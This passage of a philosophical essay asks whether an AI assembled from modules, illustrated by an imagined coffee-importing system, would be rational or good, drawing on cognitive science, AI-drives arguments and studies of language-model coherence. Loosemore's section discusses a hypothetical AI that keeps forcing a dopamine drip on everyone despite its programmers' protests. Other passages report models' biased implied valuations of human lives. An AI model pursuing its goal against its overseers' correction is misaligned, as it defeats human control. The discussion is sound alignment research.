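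Fodor also doubted that anyone would soon explain such thinking in computational terms. Language models weaken that doubt. When a prompt contains both the harvest report and the wedding invitation, the model doesn't confine either to a module for its subject, so one can affect how it interprets the other. But the models fit Fodor's claim about modules rather well, because they connect distant subjects by avoiding encapsulation.

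### Modules all the way up

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that the mind is modular throughout. Human ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and dealing with cheats. If a specialised mechanism solves each problem faster and more reliably than a general one, natural selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms. Carruthers adds that a mental computation that had to consult everything a person believes would take far too long, so each one must work with limited information.

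Neither argument is very strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a few general mechanisms with a body of specialised knowledge might do as well as many specialised ones. A system can also use a large store of information without searching all of it, just as someone can use a library without reading every book. People who are good at one kind of high-level thinking also tend to be good at others. This suggests a shared mechanism, although modules that share some components could produce the same pattern.

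Defenders of this view have mostly given up Fodor's strict encapsulation, so part of the dispute is about the word "module". How information gets from one module to another is a more useful question for anyone building an assembled system. Fodor argued that something must send each input to the right module, and that this sender could not be specialised because it would have to deal with every subject. The psychologist Clark Barrett replied that modules could put their outputs in a shared workspace, where each module takes up whatever fits its input format, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of a certain shape. The coffee system could do without its controller if it worked this way, but a fact that fits no module's format, such as the wedding, would stay in the workspace unused.

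Carruthers thinks that language lets the mind combine the outputs of separate modules. Suppose someone is looking for an object in a rectangular room with one red wall. A module for geometry produces the thought that the object is in a corner with a long wall on the left. A module for the properties of objects produces the thought that it is in a corner near the red wall. The language module receives both thoughts and uses grammar to put one description inside the other, forming a sentence that neither of the other modules could have produced. The person then says the sentence silently. The language module processes this inner speech as it would someone else's words, so the combined thought becomes available to all the other modules as new input, and the cycle can start again.

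Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues reported that adults who had to repeat a recording aloud while searching a room tended to ignore the coloured wall, as toddlers do. But in 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults could use the wall despite the repetition if they had clearer instructions or a larger room. Language probably helps people combine information without being the only way to do it. Carruthers also accepts that flexible thinking takes more than combining thoughts, because people come up with new suppositions and judge whether they are plausible. He suggests that small additions to the modules might explain this, but judging plausibility is most of what we would want explained about a rational system.

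### The four-card problem

The best-known evidence for specialised reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students got it right. Of all the students, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

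People do much better when the rule is "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 18" and the cards describe four people in a bar. More than half correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

Familiarity might explain the difference, since everyone has heard of drinking ages. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this with rules from invented cultures, such as the rule that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava was a rationed benefit that a man had to earn by getting a tattoo. In another, men with and without tattoos simply lived in different places and perhaps ate whatever grew there. Each experiment had 24 Harvard students, who each solved four problems. These are the percentages who chose the logically correct cards:

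| Type of rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, about earning a benefit | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar, purely descriptive | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar, purely descriptive | 46% | 38% |

Cosmides then reversed the rule about benefits to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, one should now check the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. Only one of 48 students in two further experiments did so. Most (67% in one experiment and 75% in the other) chose the two possible cheats, the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats, which responds to the terms of the exchange rather than the logic of the sentence.

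Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, think that people understand the story and choose whichever cards it makes relevant. They could make a rule easy to test without involving cheating. In one problem, the prince of an imaginary country boasts that everyone of working age has a job. Readers naturally think of the unemployed, and 70% chose the right cards. Only 25% did when the prince said that people over 65 have no job. A social rule could also be made hard to test. When a rule required travellers to East Africa to have a cholera vaccination, 62% chose the right cards, but only 15% did when the story said the rule was no longer in force.

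They also have an answer to the reversed rules. Someone who hears "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10" normally assumes that they will get the $10 only if they give the watch. The rule then works in both directions, so people who look for cheats are checking the rule as they understood it.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that a specialised mechanism should override a general one when both apply, and that people pick out possible cheats even when the problem contains no if-then rule. But their instructions told people to look for cheats. When Sperber and Girotto gave similar instructions, 68% of people found the possible cheats and 73% found the possible gliders (flying vehicles without an engine), although nobody thinks humans evolved a module for finding gliders. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* provides better evidence for Cosmides. It found that a distracting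 second task made people worse at an ordinary version of the puzzle but not at the version about cheating.

The effect of content is well established, but its explanation is still disputed. *The Wason Selection Task*, an analysis of hundreds of experiments, counts 15 theories of how people choose the cards. Sperber and Girotto also believe in evolved modules, including one for understanding speech, so the mind could have modules even if their explanation is right. The effect does not require modules, either. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that content also affects how language models reason, on this puzzle among others. These models did not evolve to catch cheats, though they learned from the writing of people whose ancestors had to catch them.

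Whatever causes the effect, someone who reasons well about one subject may fail at the same logic in another. An assembled system could have the same weakness. It might reliably detect suppliers who take payment without shipping anything, but miss the same logical pattern in its weather records.

### Contradictions inside one head

The psychologist Robert Kurzban argues in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010) that people contradict themselves because different modules can hold incompatible beliefs indefinitely if nothing brings them together, and no central self is in charge of removing the conflict. The part that explains a person's conduct to others may, like a press secretary, have little information about what caused it. One of the clearest examples comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed one patient's left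 hemisphere a chicken's claw and the right hemisphere a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The patient, speaking from the left hemisphere, explained that the shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed.

Gary Marcus gives a different explanation in *Kluge* (2008). A kluge is a clumsy solution that works well enough. Evolution can't start again, so it adds to what already exists. The human spine, for example, was adapted from one that suited four-legged animals, and it often hurts. Marcus argues that human memory and belief have similar histories. What people recall depends on the situation, so they easily remember evidence for what they already think and overlook the rest.

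Kurzban's explanation applies directly to the coffee system, whose vision system and market predictor can give conflicting estimates of the harvest for years because nothing connects them. Marcus's explanation applies less to an assembled AI, because engineers can remove a bad component, although in old software they often don't.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber doubt that biased reasoning is always a defect. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) they argue that humans evolved reason to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. A person reasoning alone who looks only for evidence on one side will often reach bad conclusions. But in a discussion between people who disagree, each can look for evidence for their own view, and the others will find the weak points. This works only if people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested that in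 2016 by showing people their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument.

The most striking evidence for this view comes from the four-card puzzle. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Voting can't explain the difference, because if five people each have an independent 9% chance of being right, the majority is right less than 1% of the time. Even if a group always recognised the right answer once a member had found it, groups of five would succeed only 38% of the time and groups of six 43%. The discussions must have produced solutions that no member had found alone.

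So a whole can be more reasonable than its biased parts, but each part has to be able to follow an argument, and some have to disagree. A team of language model agents might meet both conditions. The coffee system's modules don't meet the first, because a vision system can't find a flaw in a price forecast.

### A general learner that grows its own specialists

All these accounts treat specialised mechanisms as the starting point. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argues instead that specialisation develops through learning. On his view, genes supply a general learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. Areas of the brain then become specialised because they receive different information, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to route information between them.

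Cannell's main evidence is that parts of the brain can take on new functions. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area developed the features of visual cortex and gave the animals a form of sight, though poorer than normal. Blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes rely heavily on brain areas that sighted people use for vision.

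One reader objected that the same brain areas do the same jobs in almost everyone, that damage to one area can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, and that some mammals can perform complex behaviour from birth. Cannell replied that damage would destroy a learned skill just as it would an innate one, and that animals with small brains and short lives have more reason to rely on innate circuits. The ferret experiments show that evolution didn't build the auditory cortex only for sound, but they don't support Cannell's much stronger claim that the adult mind is "99.999%" a product of culture, because a brain's rewards and initial layout may strongly influence what it learns.

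If Cannell is broadly right, the human mind is a poor precedent for joining narrow systems built by different teams. The brain's specialists developed together inside one learner and adapted to each other from the start, so in this respect the brain is more like a single large network than like the coffee system. The success of general models since 2015 fits this view, though the same reader reasonably warned that a method's success in AI is weak evidence that the brain uses it.

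If Cannell is right that people mostly learn their biases, an AI trained on human data may pick up those biases however its engineers arrange its parts. Cannell thinks the most straightforward way to control how an AI turns out is to control its training. The staff who assembled the coffee system have less of that control, because each module was trained separately and the system has never been trained as a whole.

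### When reasoning and moral concern come apart

Psychopathy and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for emotion and decisions, provide some evidence on whether a mind can reason well without caring about others. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, EVR, who lost much of this area on both sides when surgeons removed a tumour. EVR still had superior intelligence and later did well on tests of moral reasoning. But he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and could not keep a job. His test scores did not predict this, and his decisions hurt him as much as they hurt anyone else.

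In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six patients with such damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. They asked everyone about 50 imaginary situations. In one, people are hiding from soldiers when a baby begins to cry, and they must decide whether it is right to smother the baby to save the others. The patients were much more willing than the other groups to approve of such acts. They gave ordinary answers when no personal harm was involved, and they rejected harm that merely suited the person doing it.

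Several other studies count against the idea that the damage removed emotion and left pure calculation. In the same year, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets any if the other refuses. A pure calculator would accept any offer above zero, but the patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues found that patients were unusually lenient towards failed attempts at murder, apparently because they gave less weight to the intention. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had suffered the damage in childhood were also more likely to approve of harming others for selfish reasons. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues showed that healthy people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several are not especially concerned about the greater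 good in other ways. Approval of smothering the baby is therefore poor evidence of either better reasoning or wider concern.

Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and remorse, but it has little relation to intelligence. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, and called both seriously wrong. But prisoners have a reason to condemn everything when a researcher asks. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners that the public considered exactly half of the acts on a list morally wrong, and asking which ones. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. Many psychopaths apparently know what other people consider wrong, so labelling harmful acts correctly doesn't establish that a person or an AI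 cares about them.

Yet psychopaths also reason poorly in some situations, as well as being selfish. In 1987 Joseph Newman and colleagues gave prisoners a card game in which the chance of losing rose steadily from 10% to 100%. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing longer and lost more money than the others. In 2010 Elsa Ermer and Kent Kiehl gave prisoners the four-card puzzle. The psychopathic prisoners did worse than the others on rules about social exchange and safety, but not on descriptive rules.

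Clinical cases show that a person can have normal intelligence and moral knowledge but very little concern for others, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect. But the best-studied cases also involve poor practical decisions, so none of them is a clear example of a fully rational mind without concern for others. The systems behind practical decision-making and concern for others seem to overlap in humans, though engineers could build an AI in which they do not.

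### How much one evolved case can prove

Neurons neither reason nor care about anyone, but people do both, so parts that lack reason and care can form a rational and decent whole. The human example is enough to show that this is possible, but we can learn very little from it about how often it happens. The roughly eight billion people alive share one evolutionary history and nearly the same brain design, so they are closer to one example than to eight billion.

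That history also gave human minds features that an assembled system lacks by default. The parts of a brain share a body and stop working if it dies, so natural selection favoured parts that work together reasonably well. Children depend on others for years, and adults live among people who remember who cheated them. These conditions probably explain much of human concern for others. A price predictor did not develop under these conditions, and its developers selected it for accurate forecasts. Someone who expects the coffee system to care about growers because humans evolved to care about each other would have to identify something in its design or training that would produce similar concern.

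## Would making the system work also make it rational?

Evolution shaped human reasoning by removing some of what failed, and people who build AI systems do something similar on purpose. Engineers test a system and fix what goes wrong, training makes a model less likely to repeat answers that scored badly, and customers abandon products that lose them money. These pressures act on results, whatever the system runs on, so they give the best non-essentialist reason to expect an assembled system to be rational.

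Some flaws in the coffee system would not last long. If the controller bought and sold the same 100 tonnes every week, the fees would reach $208,000 in a year, and somebody would notice them in the accounts. The contradiction between the vision system's harvest estimate and the market predictor's could last much longer, because the accounts would not show it. Selection removes a flaw only if the flaw leads to a bad result, somebody connects the two, and the repair costs less than the flaw.

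### Omohundro's self-improving agent

A system that looked for its own flaws could find them before they caused a loss. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to look for their own flaws, and would come to behave approximately like the rational agents of economic theory.

The argument starts by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Rewriting its own software is an unusually valuable action of this kind, because a better algorithm helps with every later task. But a careless change might alter the goal, so the system has reason to study itself and state its goal exactly before it changes anything. It also has reason to get rid of preferences that waste resources, such as circular ones. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) relies on a theorem from economics that an agent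 can rule out all such losses only if it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising them in the light of evidence.

Markets and natural selection also push systems towards rationality, since traders and predators benefit from others' mistakes. But this pressure applies only to mistakes that someone is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving system can look for every mistake it might make. Omohundro also applied this argument to systems with many components, and thought their irrationality often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. The three modules that traded in a circle among coffee suppliers are an example.

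Even if the argument succeeds, it gives more reason to expect coherence and instrumental rationality than well-founded beliefs. An agent that starts out almost certain that frost never reaches Brazil can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be wrong for years.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh separate the claim that an AI with an ordinary goal could develop in this way from the claim that it very probably would. They accept the weaker claim and find several hidden assumptions in the stronger one. One is that the losses are large enough to matter. People have inconsistent preferences and buy extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Suppose traders exploit a circular preference twice a year, costing the importer $1,500 each time, and a new controller costs $30,000. The repair would take ten years to pay for itself,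 so a sensible owner might leave the flaw alone. The pressure to fix such flaws is strongest in a competitive market where many traders look for them.

Omohundro's stronger claim also assumes that becoming fully coherent is safe. A utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that was unsure how to write down everything it valued might therefore prefer to stay inconsistent.

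Armstrong and his colleagues offer people as a counterexample, since many don't want to become more rational. A reader replied that people have short lives and learn slowly, and that giving up some mental sharpness for pleasure is only trading a means for an end. The reply is fair, but it weakens the theory it defends. As Armstrong and his colleagues point out, any sequence of decisions fits some utility function. We can therefore predict very little from "it will maximise utility" until somebody specifies what the agent cares about.

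Omohundro's argument does not apply to the coffee system, because no module represents the system as a whole and none can rewrite the controller. The importer's staff do the repairs, so the search for flaws is only as thorough as they are.

### Loosemore's incoherent nanny

Richard Loosemore also expected an advanced AI to repair itself, and concluded that the best-known disaster scenarios were extremely implausible. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discusses an imaginary AI instructed to maximise human happiness. The AI decides to force everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and carries on even when its programmers protest that this is not what they meant.

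Loosemore thinks such an AI would have to contradict itself. It would have ample evidence that its reasoning can fail, that its concepts fit the world only loosely, and that this plan resulted from a design error. Yet it would act as if its conclusion could not be wrong, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

Loosemore argues that an AI clever enough to understand its own design would notice the contradiction and probably redesign itself. It would then consist of many simple elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single goal statement could override everything else. Loosemore counted about seven billion people as working examples of this design, and found no human-level AI of the rigid kind. In a longer essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore adds that an AI capable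 of ignoring so much evidence would probably have been ignoring evidence throughout its development, so it could never have learned enough to become dangerous.

Readers on the discussion forum LessWrong replied that Loosemore had confused beliefs with goals. According to one comment in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the imagined AI can be quite humble about its beliefs. It understands the protests and accepts that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but this gives it no reason to stop, because its goal is happiness as the code defines it. Another reader described a machine programmed to maximise B001, whose programmers would have preferred B002. The machine can discover this without acquiring any reason to switch, unless it has some higher goal, such as carrying out its programmers' intentions.

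One participant objected that whether an AI's goals stay fixed depends on its architecture, and that the critics were treating a feature of some designs as universal. A critic answered that any process by which an AI changes its goals is itself the AI's real, fixed value. The participant thought this stretched the word "value" too far, since a program that crashes is following its code, but nobody would say that crashing was its goal. Loosemore conceded that certain planning systems would behave like the nanny, but said they would also behave erratically the rest of the time and so would never become intelligent enough to outwit anyone.

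The critics are right that an agent can believe "My programmers wanted something else" and still pursue almost any goal without contradiction. Loosemore's argument about development is better because it relies on selection. Suppose the coffee planner counted only the price on the contract and ordered the cheapest beans, which were mouldy. The importer would find out within weeks, and a system that took all its instructions so literally would soon be rejected. But the same process would miss a literal reading that caused no trouble in any situation the staff had tried. An AI could handle ordinary requests sensibly and still pursue a badly chosen goal in circumstances that never came up in testing.

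Loosemore was largely right about architecture. The leading general models are neural networks, which are more like a system of many adjusting elements than a logical engine with a written goal. That does not show that such systems would be inherently stable, as Loosemore also claimed.

### Drexler's services

Omohundro and Loosemore both discuss a single agent with a goal, but a system assembled from modules may never become such an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, and may do it far better than any person. Other services develop new services as people want them. Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), equate this automated development of services with general intelligence.

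Drexler argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to an agent that maximises a utility function, even if each service is such an agent. A single service can trivially meet the formal conditions for coherence. For example, a translator that only ranks possible translations of the page it is given has few ways to rank them inconsistently. But coherent services do not make the collection coherent. In the coffee system, the market predictor minimises its forecasting error and the planner minimises cost, but no single quantity has to improve whenever either succeeds.

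If customers buy services separately, selection also acts on them separately. Importers would compare harvest estimators with one another and price predictors with one another, so each kind would become good at its own task. Few people would compare combinations of the two, so an excellent estimator and an excellent predictor could continue to contradict each other.

Drexler's critics expect competition to favour agents. Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that only advises people has to wait for them, so a rival that acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. An agent can also learn more efficiently, because it can choose which data to collect. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought Drexler's ideas were important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. An owner who wants to make more money by any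 means also has an obvious reason to prefer one system that will pursue that goal with little supervision. Drexler, by contrast, sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

By late 2026 each side had some support. Developers sell models that carry out long series of actions, as Gwern expected, but engineers also divide work among agents with separate roles. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services as a subject for further study. The pressure on a whole system to be coherent depends largely on whether somebody runs and judges it as a single system.

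### Do better models contradict themselves less?

Researchers have looked for coherence in single language models, and two of the main studies seem to disagree.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences fit together. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. They repeated the questions and reversed the order of the options. Then they fitted each model's answers with a formula in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x):

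P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The model's preferences are more coherent the better a single set of utilities predicts its choices.

The formula fitted larger models better. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

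These preferences are coherent but not necessarily attractive. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The models also expressed these preferences through single-letter answers rather than actions. Combining the answers from both orderings of the options can also hide inconsistency, because a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. But the larger models were more decisive and more consistent across versions of the same question, so this effect cannot explain the whole trend.

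The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had proposed roughly the opposite trend. He wrote that many fears about misaligned AI assume a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", yet people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and are "a hot mess" of shifting aims. Companies may be a better comparison for an assembled system. A participant in a later discussion of this idea suggested that Google is more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees.

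Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same mistake, to 1, when the mistakes follow no pattern. The coffee system's price predictor can illustrate the calculation, with errors in dollars per tonne:

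| Predictor | Bias | Typical scatter | Total squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 50% |
| New | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 90% |
| New, average of nine forecasts | 10 | 10 | 200 | 50% |

The new predictor scatters much less than the old one and still has a higher error-incoherence, because its bias shrank even faster.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were more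 incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Some questions may allow a long argument to reach more answers than a short one can, and part of the incoherence would then be due to the questions.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The team also trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

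The LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, notes that in another family of models, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM's main objection is to the word "incoherence", because a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, while a system with a tiny error could be almost wholly incoherent and still be very good at achieving its goals. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

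The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences about many outcomes fit together. Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts one task. A model could rank parrots and museum paintings without any cycles and still make a different error in each of 30 long attempts to repair a program. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers before looking for a pattern, which removes much of the scatter that the other study measured. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of a model's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

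Both results matter for an assembled system. Each module may have orderly preferences, but small random errors can still build up as one module's output becomes the next one's input. The importer can reduce such errors in its forecasts by having the predictor make nine and averaging them, but it can't do this when it signs a contract.

### Uneven ability and the machinery around a model

Selection improves what people test and pay for, so it can produce a system that is excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this of AI in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that goals and environments are far too varied to rank all minds on one scale. They describe AI as "strange intelligence" that departs from the familiar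 pattern of human abilities and can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

When an image classifier makes an error such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, critics often conclude that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats that as proof that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is poor evidence that an AI can do anything else. The coffee system could plan shipments better than any human buyer and still fail to connect a grower's letter with a harvest estimate, and neither fact would settle how rational it was overall.

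Performance also depends on the software around a model. Hägele and colleagues removed much of the scatter in a model's answers by averaging them, without changing the model. So a system's rationality depends partly on how its parts are connected. Selection can act on those connections cheaply, since rewriting the code around a model usually costs much less than training a new one.

### What success selects for

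Selecting for success most reliably produces instrumental rationality, and mainly on tasks that come up often and have clear results, such as the coffee system's weekly purchases. It works less well for rare events. Suppose a severe frost comes one year in twenty and costs an unprepared importer $400,000, while enough extra stock to prevent the loss costs $10,000 a year. Going without the stock costs $20,000 a year on average, twice as much as keeping it. But the chance of no severe frost in five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and in that case the unprepared system comes out $50,000 ahead. A firm that compared the two systems over five years would therefore usually choose the worse one.

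Selection for results favours well-founded beliefs only where they affect those results, and it can even preserve a false belief. If the market predictor exaggerates shortages and this happens to cancel out an error in the planner's settings, correcting the predictor alone would make purchases worse, and the staff might well undo the correction.

Selection favours coherence when one decision depends on two estimates or preferences that conflict, or when a trader can profit from the conflict. If the vision system's harvest estimate determines which farms to visit and the market predictor's determines when to buy, both decisions may go well enough that nobody compares the two estimates for years.

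Making the system work helps least with reasonableness. If growers' letters often corrected the harvest estimates, the staff would have a reason to connect the two, and the system would begin to respond to arguments about trees. But making the system work wouldn't by itself lead it to respond to arguments about its goal. The staff measure success by how well the system buys cheap coffee, so its success can't count against that goal.

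## Would a rational system be good?

Good reasoning might still lead a system to question its goal. People sometimes abandon a goal after thinking it over or hearing an argument against it. If a rational machine did the same, and if there are good arguments for treating growers decently, it might acquire good values without its builders having to put them in.

Much of the debate is about whether an instrumentally rational system would also be reasonable enough to respond to arguments about its goal.

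### Would a successful AI be open to persuasion?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky discussed why it disturbs people that some possible minds might never agree with them. Some readers took the existence of such minds as proof that morality cannot be objective. In an online debate in 2013, one writer replied that no argument in mathematics or science would convince every possible mind either. A mind might accept that frost means a short harvest and that there has been frost, yet never conclude that the harvest will be short. Another might be certain that each ball in an urn has a one-in-four chance of being red, whatever the colours of the others. However many red balls it drew, it would still give the next one a one-in-four chance. Nobody concludes from the possibility of such minds that the age of the Earth is not an objective fact.

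That is a fair defence of moral truth, but an AI would also have to discover the truth and act on it. Another participant argued that a successful AI would do so, based on three premises:

- Many possible minds are rational, and a rational mind is open to persuasion.
- AI researchers are trying to build minds of this kind.
- A mind can work out what is moral, or good arguments can show it.

The participant's claim was only about what a well-meaning and fairly successful research project would produce, not that an argument could reform a device as simple as a pocket calculator.

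One critic objected that a goal is not a claim about the world, so evidence cannot refute it. Once programmers have a method for predicting the results of each action, they can write an agent that picks whichever action leads to a chosen outcome. Such an agent would listen to arguments about how to buy cheap coffee but ignore an argument for giving it up, because being persuaded would not make the coffee cheaper. The optimist answered that nobody considers people very rational if they reject good arguments that don't suit them, and that a well-meaning project would be unlikely to produce such a machine.

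The critic then accused the optimist of using "rational" in two senses, "effective" and "like a human". The optimist pointed out that some humans are effective. The critic replied that some quadrilaterals are squares, but squaring one side still doesn't give the area of every quadrilateral. The critic was right about the logic, since the coffee system could become a superb buyer even if a grower's letter had no way to change the planner's goal. That left the optimist with only the premise about aims, that researchers want persuadable machines and so will probably build them.

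Another critic doubted that researchers would succeed in building the kind of mind they intended. The optimist thought that a failed attempt at a rational machine would produce a harmless fool, whereas a failed attempt to program in moral rules could be dangerous. This repeats the ambiguity, because a machine that ignores moral arguments may still be highly effective. The optimist also argued that the range of possible minds is a poor guide to which ones people will build, since researchers don't choose at random. That is a better answer, but its strength depends on how precise the target is. One participant compared the problem to hitting the side of a barn from a hundred paces, which is easy, or hitting a coin on it, which is not.

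The premise about morality got less attention. One participant suggested that human morality might not appeal to minds that developed differently. The optimist answered that any agents will need some kind of morality if they live together, can hurt or please one another, and have to share limited resources. This is plausible among agents of similar power. A much stronger agent could instead work out how much it can take from the others without ruining them. A large importer that buys from hundreds of small growers is in roughly this position, since it only needs to pay them enough to keep them planting.

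### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The critics were relying on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The few exceptions include an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind, which might be unable to hold a complicated goal.

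Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, if it is possible to work out how to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, that agent needs no special defect or complication, so the only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people could easily work out how to make a great many. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to be slightly less intelligent than a paid paperclip-maker could be, so as not to notice that its goal was pointless.

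The coffee system's planner is a small example of reasoning that does not depend on the goal. Suppose frost has damaged the farms. If the importer pays the growers now, the coffee costs $300,000 and the growers keep $60,000 after expenses. If it waits until they are desperate for cash, the coffee costs $270,000 and they keep only $10,000, because they have to borrow in the meantime. The planner picks the schedule with the lowest value of

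cost − w × growers' income

where w is how much the goal values a dollar in a grower's pocket. With w = 0, which is the staff's original goal, the planner waits. If w is above 0.6, it pays now. The forecasts, the search and the arithmetic are equally good in both cases, so a test of the planner's reasoning would not reveal w.

### Hume's merchant and Armstrong's challenge

The thesis owes a lot to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account to find out how much money will pay a debt. If the merchant had no interest in paying debts or buying anything, the total would not affect what the merchant did. Hume accepted that a desire can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if the person chooses means that will not work. Otherwise, he thought, it is not contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction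 of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

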